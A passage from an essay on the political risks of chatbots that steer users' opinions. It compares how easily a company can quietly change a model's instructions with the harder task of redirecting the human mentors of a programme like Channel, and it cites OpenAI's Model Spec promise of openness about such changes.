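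A company could ignore governments and write its own list, but its owners and managers change, and a government can put pressure on them. A chatbot's target would also be much easier to change than that of a program like Channel. A minister who wanted Channel's mentors to target different opinions would have to persuade or replace them, and some would probably resign and talk to a newspaper. A company can change a model's instructions in an afternoon, and users may not notice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises more openness when the company significantly adapts its models' behavior, including because of local laws. That would at least give users a chance to object, provided the company kept its promise against a government's wishes.
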